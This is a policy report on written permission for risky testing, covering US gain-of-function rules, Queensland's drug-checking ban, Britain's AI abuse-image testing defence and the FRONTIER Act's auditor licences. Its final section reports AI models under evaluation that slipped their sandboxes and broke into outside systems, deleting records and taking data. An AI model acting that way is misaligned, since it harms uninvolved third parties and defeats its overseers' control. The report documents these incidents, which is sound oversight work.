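OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond when CyberScoop asked them for comment on the launch. Anthropic's disclosure policy at the time protected people who looked for security vulnerabilities and did no more than necessary to prove them. Anthropic told researchers not to reveal a flaw to others without notice from the company, but said it supported their right to publish and wanted only to coordinate the timing.

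## Formal permission narrowed or withdrawn, 2025 and 2026

AI evaluators have asked for written safe harbours because a developer can otherwise end their access at any time. Governments can also withdraw written permission. In 2025 the US government suspended pathogen research it had reviewed and was funding, and the Australian state of Queensland banned drug-checking services that its previous government had licensed and funded.

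### The order of May 2025

American research institutions had prepared for a new federal policy on risky pathogen research that was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which required the White House science office to revise or replace the policy within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025).

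The order, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), concerned gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger traits. It warned that unrestricted research of this kind could cause widespread deaths and accused the Biden administration of overseeing it too loosely. It called such research dangerous if it could have significant consequences for society and sought or achieved any of seven outcomes, which included making a pathogen more harmful, more transmissible or resistant to treatment.

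The National Institutes of Health (NIH) stopped accepting applications for dangerous gain-of-function research on 7 May and warned that it intended to suspend existing funding. NIH's *Terminating or Suspending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research* (2025) began the suspensions on 18 June, "effective immediately". Scientists had until 30 June to check their own projects for any such research the agency had missed. The White House order allowed exceptions, which agency heads were to report to the science office, but NIH announced that it would not accept requests for them.

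### Forty suspended projects

In July NIH suspended 40 projects. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on HIV and tuberculosis, counted at least 22 tuberculosis awards among them. NIH had classified 12 of these as research that could make the tuberculosis bacterium resistant to treatment. The group replied that most of the suspended studies used common techniques to study how the bacterium already resists drugs or evades the immune system, and that some aimed to weaken the bacterium.

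The group has an interest in tuberculosis funding, but other evidence supports its complaint. It cites a Washington Post report that NIH's deputy director, Matthew Memoli, added to the suspensions nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that the agency's own reviewers had considered safe. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*, points out that tuberculosis spreads slowly and responds to antibiotics, so scientists do not usually expect it to cause a dangerous outbreak. Some of the other suspended projects studied antibodies and did not use pathogens directly.

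People who wanted tougher rules also disliked the list. The molecular biologist Richard Ebright, a prominent critic of gain-of-function research, said it left out dozens of projects on SARS, MERS and bird flu viruses. He accused NIH's virology staff of failing to report them (Britschgi, 2025, *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*). Ebright was inferring the staff's motives from the omissions. Both sides could be right about the list, because officials were applying a broad new definition before the policy meant to replace the old rules was ready.

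The 120-day deadline passed on 2 September 2025 without a policy. The science office had already missed an August deadline for new rules on synthetic DNA. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who advised NIH until it let him go in August, told Britschgi that officials had been arguing over how much the public would see and whether agencies could bypass the rules on national security grounds. The new policy is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. The suspensions were to last at least until the policy was in place, so the delay prolonged them for the scientists affected.

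### What the 2026 policy prohibits and reviews

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) divides research into four categories.

| Research | Federal funding | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function research | Prohibited | Researchers and institutions declare whether their work qualifies, and the funding agency checks |
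| Research that could potentially become dangerous gain-of-function research | Allowed after a review to ensure that it does not meet the prohibited definition | A new independent body makes a recommendation to the funding agency |
| Research in a "country of concern", or abroad by an institution or person of concern | Prohibited | Senior officials draw up the lists |
| Other foreign research that could pose a threat, in countries with inadequate oversight | Allowed after a risk assessment | The head of the funding agency |

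The ban is wider than the 2025 order's definition. It includes research with a "substantial risk" of producing one of the seven outcomes, even if nobody intends it, and it covers making animals or plants, not only people, more susceptible to disease. It applies to any harmful microorganism, listed or not. Researchers may not use federal money to recreate an extinct pathogen or to make mirror organisms, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules found in natural life.

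A scientist planning a borderline experiment first analyses its risks and benefits with a committee of at least five experts at their institution. If an agency is considering funding the work, the scientist must then write a full assessment and a plan for changing the experiment so that it cannot become the prohibited kind. The independent body should normally respond within 90 days, or within 30 in a declared emergency or a case critical to national security. According to Nickels, agencies wanted a way round the rules. The faster review is the policy's only concession to them, and the text contains no explicit waiver of the ban.

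If funded research unexpectedly meets the definition of prohibited work, the scientist must stop immediately and tell the agency within 24 hours. The scientist and the institution can lose their current funding for failing to recognise and report such work, and can become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. The independent body may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that research is not covered. Grant terms must make compliance material to the government's payment decisions, so an institution that lies about compliance could face a claim under the False Claims Act, the federal law against defrauding the government.

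The policy attaches conditions to federal money and is not a general licence to experiment. Institutions that take no federal funds are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures, although ignoring this advice may affect their chances of funding later. Institutions that take federal money must report each year on risky research funded by others, but the policy does not prohibit that research. According to a footnote, stopping all of it would require legislation. Purely computational research is exempt unless it involves a foreign entity of concern, though the science office will convene a group to monitor the combination of biology and AI.

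The policy also leaves the Select Agent Program's registration rules unchanged. A laboratory can therefore be allowed to keep a dangerous virus and still lose the funding for an experiment it wanted to do.

### The government's reasons and the scientists' objections

Jay Bhattacharya, NIH's director, argued that some research is too risky to pursue, that everyone in biomedicine must watch for risks, and that funders should be accountable as well as scientists (Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026)). He also said that funding agencies would no longer assess their own work. Under the old system, the agency paying for an experiment decided whether it needed closer review, which was a weakness. But the funding agencies will set up the new body, and it can only make recommendations to them.

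The evidence on benefits does not settle whether a ban was justified. *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, found broad agreement that experiments enhancing potential pandemic pathogens carry safety and security risks. The experiments have also taught scientists how pathogens infect people, but experts disagree about how far they have led directly to vaccines or treatments.

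The objections to the policy's wording are more persuasive. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter controls, said its possible implementations "range from too permissive to too restrictive" (Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). The immunologist Gigi Gronvall believes the government intended to discourage infectious-disease research in general. She points out that scientists run experiments because they cannot predict the results, a serious problem when failing to recognise a prohibited result can bring a five-year penalty.

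The policy partly answers Gronvall by excluding outcomes that experts would consider possible but highly unlikely. It gives much less guidance on how to weigh harm against benefit. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP, in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting useful research. ASPR's summary, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), states that the policy is not intended to impede basic or applied research. Scientists whose tuberculosis grants were suspended under a similar definition have reason to want a more precise assurance.

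### No single start date

The policy sets several deadlines, though news reports gave mid-November 2026 as the date it would take effect. Agencies had 90 days, until 18 October, to create the review body and 120 days, until 17 November, to issue guidance to institutions. Institutions have 180 days, until 16 January 2027, to set up their committees. Another passage gives government departments 180 days to issue their own guidance. Each date is eight days later if counted from 28 July, when the White House released the policy. UCLA (2026) told its researchers that they did not need to take immediate action.

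In *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH promised to lift the suspension of these projects as soon as agencies had issued their guidance and the review body existed. There seems to have been no public announcement by early December that both conditions had been met, so it is unclear whether the November date changed anything for a scientist whose grant NIH had suspended 17 months earlier.

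### Queensland ends its drug-checking services

Queensland's Labor government announced funding for drug checking in March 2024. Two providers received contracts to work at fixed sites and festivals, along with substance authorities, which are activity licences under the state's Medicines and Poisons Act. The CheQpoint service had sites in Brisbane and on the Gold Coast.

The Liberal National Party won power late in 2024 and announced it would scrap the services. Both sites closed in April 2025 after the government did not renew their contract, according to The Medical Republic's *Drug services cut, but justification MIA*. *Push for release of Queensland drug testing report*, from the Royal Australian College of General Practitioners, noted that CheQpoint had detected nitazenes, very strong synthetic opioids, a few days before one site closed.

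The licences remained in force after the contract was lost. Health minister Tim Nicholls acknowledged in the *Health Legislation Amendment Bill (No. 2) 2025 Statement of Compatibility* (Nicholls, 2025) that the official who issued substance authorities could not refuse or cancel one merely because the government disapproved of drug checking, so a privately funded service could still operate lawfully. One such service, the Brisbane site, had been due to reopen on 5 September, according to RACGP's *Queensland Government bans pill testing*, and its operator, The Loop Australia, said it was ready to run without public money.

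On the night of 18 September, Queensland's parliament ended that possibility by passing a ban. The government had added the ban to a broader health bill at a late stage, so no parliamentary committee examined it (The Medical Republic's *Queensland defies evidence, health experts*).

Amendments in Queensland Parliament's *Health Legislation Amendment Bill (No. 2) 2025* (2025) ended existing authorities for drug checking on the day the law commenced. Providers had 30 days to dispose of any drugs they held. The ban also applied to pending applications, and nobody could claim compensation or a refund of fees. Laboratories may still analyse illegal drugs for police investigations, medical treatment and general research, but the research exception does not allow them to advise individuals about drugs they have. British ministers make a similar distinction for drug testing at festivals.

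Nicholls also had to consider whether the ban infringed human rights. He accepted that it could prevent providers from recovering money they had spent in reliance on their authorities. But he concluded that it did not infringe human rights, because every authority holder was a corporation and only individuals have human rights under Queensland law.

The government said it banned pill testing because there is no safe way to take illegal drugs and checking them may send the wrong message. On the night of the vote, it released a University of Queensland evaluation that it had held since June. The evaluators called the services "valuable harm reduction" and recommended expanding them. Ministers pointed instead to how little behaviour had changed: two in five visitors threw their drugs away, and a fifth planned to use a smaller amount (The Nightly's *Queensland becomes first state to ban pill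 testing*).

Those figures are a weak argument for a ban. Two in five is about twice the share of visitors who handed over further drugs at The Loop's 2016 festival in England, although the two studies may have measured disposal differently. The government had a better point about lasting effects. Only 43 people completed the follow-up survey, too few to show much either way, and five of them had stopped using at least one drug.

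Other Australian governments kept their services. Victoria opened a permanent site in Melbourne in 2025, and New South Wales was running a year-long trial at festivals, according to Mixmag's *QLD becomes first state to ban pill testing*. The Australian Capital Territory, which had funded drug checking before Queensland did, also continued. These governments had access to much of the same research, so Queensland's new government probably based its decision more on its views on drugs than on the evaluation.

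### How licences, grants and tolerance end

The table compares the two withdrawals with the British Home Office's intervention at Parklife in 2023, which ended a tolerance arrangement.

| | NIH grants, 2025 | Queensland licences, 2025 | Parklife memorandum, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Six weeks' warning, then immediate suspension | Known government opposition, but a late amendment | 48 hours |
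| Stated reason | Risk of a pandemic and poor oversight | Drug checking sends the wrong message | The law had always required a licence |
| Transition | Suspension until a new system was ready | 30 days to dispose of drugs, with no further testing | None |
| Challenge | No requests for exceptions | No compensation or refund | Organisers threatened judicial review |
| Who decided | The president and a funding agency | The state parliament | A ministry |

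Queensland is the only one of the three cases in which a government cancelled an activity licence. The licence gave some protection, since it outlasted the funding by five months and ministers had to publish their reasons and win a vote to end it, whereas the Home Office stopped the testing at Parklife with a message. But the vote was only a small obstacle for a government with a majority in a single-chamber parliament. Parliament also had powers that the licensing official lacked, including the power to cancel valid licences and rule out compensation.

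These two withdrawals don't show how often formal permission fails, because withdrawals attract more attention than routine annual renewals. A fair comparison would require counting how many licences and tolerance arrangements survive a change of government, which nobody seems to have done.

For both NIH and Queensland, withdrawing funding was easier than withdrawing permission. NIH did not need to revoke anyone's right to hold a pathogen, and Queensland closed both CheQpoint sites while their licences were still valid. A tester funded by the government that licenses it may have to stop work even though it still has a licence. Private funding would have kept the Brisbane site open only until the September vote.

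A formal licence does not always give its holder a better claim to compensation than written toleration does. In the 2012 Dutch case, a court found enforcement disproportionate because the authority had not considered compensating someone whose written toleration it was withdrawing. Queensland's providers had held full licences, but the law that cancelled those licences ruled out any compensation.

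## Statutes for AI testers: permission to test and licences to audit, November 2025 to September 2026

On 12 November 2025, two months after Queensland's parliament voted to cancel its drug checkers' licences, the British government tabled amendments to a crime bill. They would let selected people test, without committing an offence, whether AI models can produce child sexual abuse images and other illegal pornography.

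American legislators focused more on checking the companies that build the most powerful models. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual third-party audits, and California's SB 813 and AB 1405 deal with standards, a register of auditors and the designation of independent verification organisations (IVOs). The FRONTIER Act, a July 2026 bill in Congress, would have the federal government license IVOs.

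The British law in effect provides for activity licences, which will allow an authorised tester to produce an illegal image lawfully but will not give them a right to use a company's model. The FRONTIER Act provides for auditor licences, under which an American IVO would have a right to see a company's records and systems but no exemption from criminal law.

### Britain's testing defence

In Britain it is a crime to make or possess an indecent image of a child, even if a computer generated it. The Home Office's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*, which explains the amendments, states that companies could not test whether a model would produce such images without breaking the law or taking a serious legal risk. Developers therefore could not tell when a safeguard had failed or whether a repair had worked.

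Ministers supported their case with figures from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity that finds child abuse images online and has them removed. Its confirmed reports of AI-generated material rose from 199 in the first ten months of 2024 to 426 in the same months of 2025, according to the UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025). Each report refers to a web page, which may hold many images. The total number of images and videos fell from 6,459 to 5,560, but the number in the most severe category rose. The UK Government's factsheet on the finished law, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), gives a figure of 3,443 AI-generated videos for the whole of 2025, and the increase it reports implies about 13 in 2024.

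The bill had already allowed ministers to authorise tests for child abuse images. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, the Home Office minister Hanson (2025) explained that the new clauses would extend this power to extreme pornography, intimate images made or shared without consent, and text such as advice on how to groom a child. The bill became law on 29 April 2026, according to *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (DWF, 2026), a law firm's briefing for police forces.

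Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) lets a secretary of state make regulations that give authorised people a defence when they test technology for one of two purposes. The first is to investigate whether somebody built or adapted a tool, such as an image generator trained on abuse images, to make prohibited material. The second is to check whether a tool, such as an ordinary commercial model with weak safeguards, could be used to make such material.

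The Act lists the offences to which the defence can apply. The main list has twelve entries, including making and possessing indecent images of children, sharing intimate photographs, possessing extreme pornography and possessing a manual on child abuse. Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own lists. Ministers can change all three by regulations.

### Who may test, and on what terms

The Act contains no criteria for choosing testers and leaves the choice to the secretary of state, who can authorise anyone from a large company to a single researcher. When announcing the plan, the UK Government gave AI developers and charities such as the IWF as examples. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* (2025) describes the IWF as one of the few charities in the world with a licence to search for abuse material. Ministers could also authorise officials in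 their own departments, according to the Home Office memorandum. The government could authorise universities and independent evaluators but has not promised to do so.

The regulations may attach conditions to an authorisation, make it a crime punishable by a fine to break them, and allow ministers to vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation. They may also set fees to recover the cost of processing applications and monitoring testers. The government promised to bring together experts in AI and child safety to design safeguards that protect sensitive data, prevent leaks and support the researchers' wellbeing. In the Lords, the minister promised "strict mandatory operational safeguards", as Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records.

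The Home Office gave three reasons for leaving so much to regulations. The people who need authorisation may change, and a delay in approving a new tester could leave a dangerous tool unexamined. AI changes quickly, so technical conditions in an Act of Parliament might soon be out of date. Because the underlying offences are serious, officials also wanted to work out the requirements in detail before anyone relied on the defence.

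The regulations will create a defence to child abuse offences and may create new offences, so both Houses of Parliament must approve them. Parliament will have no say in individual authorisations. The UK Government described choosing a tester and setting its conditions as "essentially a contractual or regulatory process".

These are good reasons to keep technical conditions out of the Act, but not to leave out a basic defence. Section 111 came into force on 29 June 2026 and gave ministers the power to make regulations. They appear to have made none by early December, so nobody has the defence yet. A British developer that ran these tests in the autumn of 2026 faced the same legal risk that the Home Office had described a year earlier. New Zealand's temporary Act on drug checking avoided such a gap.

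### An activity licence in the form of a defence

The British testing defence will lack the usual advantages of a statutory defence, because testers will need authorisation first and may have to pay for it, and a minister can withdraw it. In practice it will work like the Home Office's licences for drug checkers, which also depend on how quickly and generously one government department uses its discretion.

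The protection will cover only the listed crimes. It will not stop a company from closing a tester's account or suing for breach of contract, so an authorised charity will still need the developer's cooperation unless it can download the model. It will not change foreign law. US federal law has no general exception for these tests, which is a problem for a British tester whose chosen model runs on American servers. The defence does not protect people who test whether models will help with weapons or cyberattacks.

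The list omits an offence that could matter to testers. The Act made it a crime to make, adapt or supply a tool for generating fake intimate images of people, and this offence came into force on the same day as the testing power. A tester who fine-tuned a model to find out whether it would undress people in photographs might be accused of adapting it for that use. The Act protects someone who took all reasonable steps to prevent images of people who had not consented, but the tester would have to prove having done so. Ministers could solve the problem by adding the offence to the list.

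Some testers may be able to avoid the authorisation process by working for Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator. The Act makes it an offence, punishable by up to five years in prison, to possess a tool made or adapted for creating child abuse images. People whom Ofcom employs or engages in its online safety work, or who assist it in that work, have a defence, so an evaluator under contract would not need a minister's authorisation to hold such a tool for that work. According to the factsheet, the Protection of Children Act 1978, which covers the images themselves, has similar defences.

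Before the Act, it was legal to possess specialised models for making abuse images, but not the images themselves. Once the new offence takes effect, researchers without authorisation or a connection to Ofcom will commit a crime if they download one of these models to study it. The offence had not yet taken effect when the testing power came into force in June. The UK Government says the offence is aimed at offenders who optimise models for abuse and will not criminalise AI developers. It does not mention independent researchers in that assurance, and the offence has no general defence for research.

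### Permission without a duty to test

The main objection in Britain was that testing would remain voluntary. Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a children's charity, welcomed the measure but told the BBC that "this cannot be optional". She wanted the law to require developers to test.

Baroness Kidron, a peer who campaigns for children's safety online, proposed an amendment that would have required every provider of an online service to assess how likely people were to use the service to create child abuse images, according to the UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill*. A provider already subject to the Online Safety Act would have had two working days to report any risk to Ofcom. In the Lords, Kidron said companies would also have to deal with a risk within 14 days. She accepted that testers needed protection but called the government's measure "permission, not obligation", according to Westminster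 Brief's *Crime and Policing Bill*. The amendment would have added the duty to the section on image generators, which became law without it.

The objection is sound, because a developer that suspects its model has a problem may prefer not to test it when a bad result could force it to delay a release. A legal defence removes the legal reason for avoiding the test but not the commercial one. The defence also has to come before any duty to test, because Parliament could hardly require companies to run tests that were still crimes. The unfinished regulations therefore delay both voluntary tests and a testing duty.

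In December 2026 the British business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, also rejected a wider law that would require independent testing of advanced models. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports his argument that frontier AI development is concentrated in the United States and China, and that acting alone could restrict Britain's access to it. His worry is reasonable for a general testing requirement, since a developer could release a model in Britain late or not at all. It is less persuasive for a requirement limited to child abuse images, which Britain prohibits wherever the model comes from.

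### Two kinds of audit in the FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (text dated 22 July 2026), a U.S. House bill by the California Republican Jay Obernolte, would require companies to pay for outside scrutiny. It will lapse if Congress doesn't enact it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

The bill concerns catastrophic risks, which it defines as foreseeable risks that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve weapons assistance that the public could not get elsewhere, a cyberattack or serious crime by the model without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. The bill does not cover bias, privacy or most everyday harms.

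There would be two kinds of audit, and only one would require a licensed auditor.

| | Compliance audit | IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered, by figures for the past three years | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |
| Main question | Did the company follow its own safety framework? | Are the framework and the company's handling of risks good enough? |
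| Auditor | A competent third party, with no licence | An IVO with a licence from the Commerce Department |
| Frequency | Every year | At least every six months |

Both apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Officials could raise this threshold but not lower it. Raising it would protect small companies from growing obligations as computing becomes cheaper. But if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing, covering those models would require a new law.

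The compliance audit is easier than the assessment an IVO would have to make. An auditor can compare a company's promises with its records, much as an accountant checks whether a firm followed its own controls. An IVO would have to decide whether the company's precautions were adequate, which the bill defines as making a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. No laboratory test can determine that, so the IVO would have to estimate how likely a disaster is, how bad it would be and how much good the model will do.

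### How an IVO would get and lose its licence

An organisation would apply to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. It would submit a plan describing its tests and methods, how it would update them, how it would recommend repairs and check that the developer had made them, and the qualifications of its staff and subcontractors. The Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan was adequate to ensure that the models the applicant assessed met the required standard.

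The bill lists findings that would oblige the Under Secretary to revoke a licence:

- The IVO's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate.
- The IVO departs from its plan in a way that seriously weakens its work.
- A change compromises its independence from the industry.
- Models it verified turn out not to meet the required standard.
- New technology makes its methods obsolete.
- It fails to meet its other duties under the bill.

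An IVO could keep its licence after a model fell short if it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate repair, and the developer had ignored it. This gives assessors a strong reason to document weaknesses. It may also encourage them to list every conceivable weakness to protect themselves, which would make the serious ones harder to find.

The bill specifies no hearing, notice period or appeal for an IVO about to lose its licence, although officials could add these by regulation. Developers would be treated better, because if the Commerce Secretary restricted a model in an emergency, its developer could ask for a hearing and would receive a decision within 30 days.

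### Access, reports and emergencies

The access rules would be a large improvement on testing by invitation. A developer would have to give its IVO timely access to unredacted documents, staff, systems and anything else reasonably necessary for the assessment. The developer could impose only narrow security and confidentiality rules to protect trade secrets and business information. The IVO would describe any serious limits on its access in its report.

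The IVO would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften it first. The developer would then have 14 days to explain what it was doing about the recommendations, and the IVO would have another seven days to say whether those steps were enough. By the thirtieth day, the developer would send the government its own account with the IVO's opinion, and publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report.

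If the IVO decided between regular reports that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to warn both sides. The government could also order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after an accident. If the IVO concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary as soon as practicable, and within 72 hours.

The Secretary could then issue a provisional order suspending or restricting the model for up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed. A company that defied an order would face a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully defied one could go to prison for up to ten years.

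A developer that refused access or failed to hire an IVO would face a penalty of up to $1 million a day for each violation. This part of the bill would apply only to companies with at least $5 billion in revenue over three years. For a company at that minimum, one violation lasting a year could cost about a fifth of its annual revenue. For a company ten times larger, it could cost about 2 per cent, so the publicity might matter more than the penalty to the biggest developers.

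The IVO would have less control over what the public learned, because the bill makes the developer responsible for publishing the report and gives the IVO no right to publish its own version. The developer could remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, its methods of preventing risks, public safety, national security or people's privacy, but would have to describe and justify the cuts. Federal and participating state officials could challenge redactions they considered too broad. The public could not use freedom of information law to obtain the full report from the government.

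The bill would give officials 180 days to write the licensing rules. Developers would have to hire an IVO within a year of the first licence going to an IVO with room for a client. Even if Congress had passed the bill on the day it was dated and officials had used their full 180 days, no developer would have needed an IVO before January 2028.

### What an IVO could still be sued or prosecuted for

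The bill would protect a licensed IVO from civil claims for losses resulting from the catastrophic risk of a model it had assessed. The only exception would be for death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that had met its obligations and followed the government's guidance could not be guilty of wilful misconduct. The bill takes its definition of the term from a federal law that shields makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products.

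Some protection is reasonable, because an assessor with a few dozen staff could not pay for a billion-dollar disaster and might not find an insurer willing to cover one. But this immunity is very broad. The exception covers only physical injury and death, so a company that lost $2 billion in an AI cyberattack could not sue an IVO that had knowingly approved the dangerous model. The bill bans IVOs from knowingly making false statements, but its civil penalties for breaches of the assessment rules apply only to developers. A dishonest IVO would lose its licence and might be prosecuted under the general law against lying to federal agencies, while a careless one would risk little more than its licence.

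The immunity also wouldn't cover the ordinary risks of testing. If an IVO's test damaged a stranger's network and cost the owner $200,000, the owner could sue, because the loss would be far too small to count as catastrophic. The bill wouldn't protect an IVO from a developer's claim that it had leaked a secret, either. It contains no defence to any crime, so an IVO would still need separate permission to attack a live system, hold a listed pathogen or handle abuse images.

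The bill also leaves unclear whether its immunity would cover small specialist evaluators working as subcontractors. An IVO could subcontract part of an assessment, such as the biology tests, to an organisation with particular expertise. The subcontractor would take on every relevant obligation, including the rules on conflicts of interest and confidentiality. But the immunity applies to "an IVO", which the bill defines as a licensed organisation. A court might extend it to subcontractors because they "stand in the place of" the IVO.

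| | British testing defence | IVO licence under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal liability | A defence to listed sexual offences, once regulations exist | No protection |
| Civil liability | No protection | Immunity for losses from catastrophic risks, with a narrow exception |
| Access to the model | No right | A right to systems, staff and unredacted records |
| Duty on developers | None | Must hire an IVO if they are large enough |
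| Who can end it | A secretary of state | The Under Secretary, who must revoke the licence on certain findings |

### State laws and researchers without a licence

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from enforcing laws that impose new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning audits, risk disclosures or incident reports related to catastrophic risk. The ban would probably cover a requirement for annual third-party audits like the one in Illinois's SB 315. A register of auditors like California's is harder to classify, because it regulates auditors more than developers. States could still designate IVOs, but this would matter much less if they could not require developers to hire one.

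The ban would also affect researchers without a licence. It covers state laws that would make developers open their models, data or test results to outside assessors of catastrophic risk, so a state could not give a university team a right of access for this purpose. States could still protect researchers in ways that placed no new duty on developers. For example, Arkansas's exception for adversarial testing should survive because it concerns the criminal law on abuse images.

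The bill would give researchers a confidential way to report serious incidents to the federal government. Officials would have to review a developer's report, but could choose whether to review one from a member of the public. The bill doesn't protect people who report incidents from a ban or a lawsuit over the test that uncovered the problem, for example if they jailbroke a model against its terms of service.

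Licensed audits might even weaken the case for such a safe harbour, since a company could say that independent experts had already examined its models. But an IVO would examine catastrophic risks at a few of the largest developers. Much of the research that led to bans and warnings concerned matters such as copyright, which an IVO would have no duty to examine. Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, values outside evaluators partly for their varied perspectives and expertise.

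### Whether auditors should need a licence

Supporters of a formal profession can point to the disorder of the present market. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes efforts to check AI systems as fragmented and "largely ad hoc". A buyer or regulator who receives two favourable reports can hardly tell which assessor was competent. A licence would set a minimum standard, and private IVOs would spare the government from hiring all the necessary experts itself.

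The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading AI developers, described a more flexible role for outsiders, who can test a company's safety conclusions with different methods or supply expertise and staff that the company lacks. It thought the right mix of these roles depended on the model and other circumstances. This flexibility suits a developer that wants help with a specialised question, such as whether a model understands virology, but it is a weaker check on a developer that wants to avoid such questions. The forum was writing a year before the FRONTIER Act.

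A more serious difficulty is that nobody yet knows how to do all the work that a licence would certify. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) accepts that outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest and find risks that companies miss, but calls effective assessment an open technical and policy problem. Evaluations often fail to measure what their designers intended, assessors cannot easily predict how people will use a model, and experts disagree about which risks matter most.

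That difficulty affects the FRONTIER Act's licensing test, which requires a plan adequate to "ensure" that models are acceptably safe. If the Under Secretary applied this strictly, few applicants could honestly pass. If officials approved plans anyway, the licence would suggest more certainty than the methods could support, and a developer could use a favourable report to reassure customers. The bill seems to allow for some of this, since an IVO would have to keep updating its methods and could lose its licence if they became obsolete. A more modest licence could certify that an assessor was competent and independent, and leave the assessor to state in its reports how confident it was in each finding.

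Another weakness is that developers would choose and pay the IVOs that judged them, and an IVO with one large client might hesitate to offend it. The bill bars payments that depend on the result of a compliance audit, and financial interests between the two sides, but it leaves most of these rules for IVOs to the Under Secretary. It requires Congress's auditors to report every year on whether IVOs are independent, how many there are and what keeps new ones out. Few developers are large enough to need an IVO, so a new one might struggle to find even one client.

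## AI tests that reached outside systems, July to September 2026

Between July and September 2026, four AI developers and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that models under test had attacked or broken into the systems of outsiders who had not agreed to take part. A developer cannot consent to a test of someone else's computer, the same problem that led to the Iowa courthouse arrests.

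In most of the tests, a model had to break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of information. Testers had switched off some of the safeguards on public models to measure the models' full abilities.

| Developer of the model | Who ran the test | Outsiders affected | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI | Hugging Face, a Modal customer and account holders on other services | Hugging Face |
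| Anthropic | Anthropic, in environments built by Irregular | Several unnamed organisations, in four incidents | Anthropic, in a later review |
| Meta | Irregular | One unnamed organisation | Not announced |
| Google | Irregular | Three companies | Not announced |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | AISI | GitHub and some of its users | AISI |

### OpenAI's own test

No outside evaluator took part in the test that led to the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI (2026), its models were supposed to be cut off from the internet but found previously unknown flaws in the software around them. They then searched Hugging Face for the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm three days later. By 21 July, OpenAI had traced the attack to its own models, told Hugging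 Face and made its involvement public.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the models obtained a limited amount of private data and took control of a customer's application on Modal, a cloud service. In late May, an internal team had noticed models reaching the internet without permission. In early July, security staff dealt with a related failure and let the tests resume, but the leaders responsible did not understand how significant the earlier activity was.

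OpenAI locked away the main model involved and delayed some training. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, investigated the models' behaviour and published their own report on 26 August. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's cooperation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

### Tests in environments built by Irregular

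Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs in response to OpenAI's announcement and described what it found in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Irregular, a company that builds and runs security tests, had supplied the test environments. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open.

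One model attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. Another published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, and used what it collected to enter a security company's systems. A third broke into a company's application but stopped after concluding it was real. Anthropic identified the incidents on 24 July and notified Irregular and the affected organisations it could reach on 27 July. Those organisations had not noticed the incidents. Anthropic declined to name them, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

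In August, while collecting records for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others as severe. Anthropic also disclosed in its September assessment that the model in the first case had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. METR agreed to investigate all four incidents.

Meta confirmed on 5 August that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into another organisation's systems. A spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", Gold reported for CNN in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it would publish a full account after its investigation.

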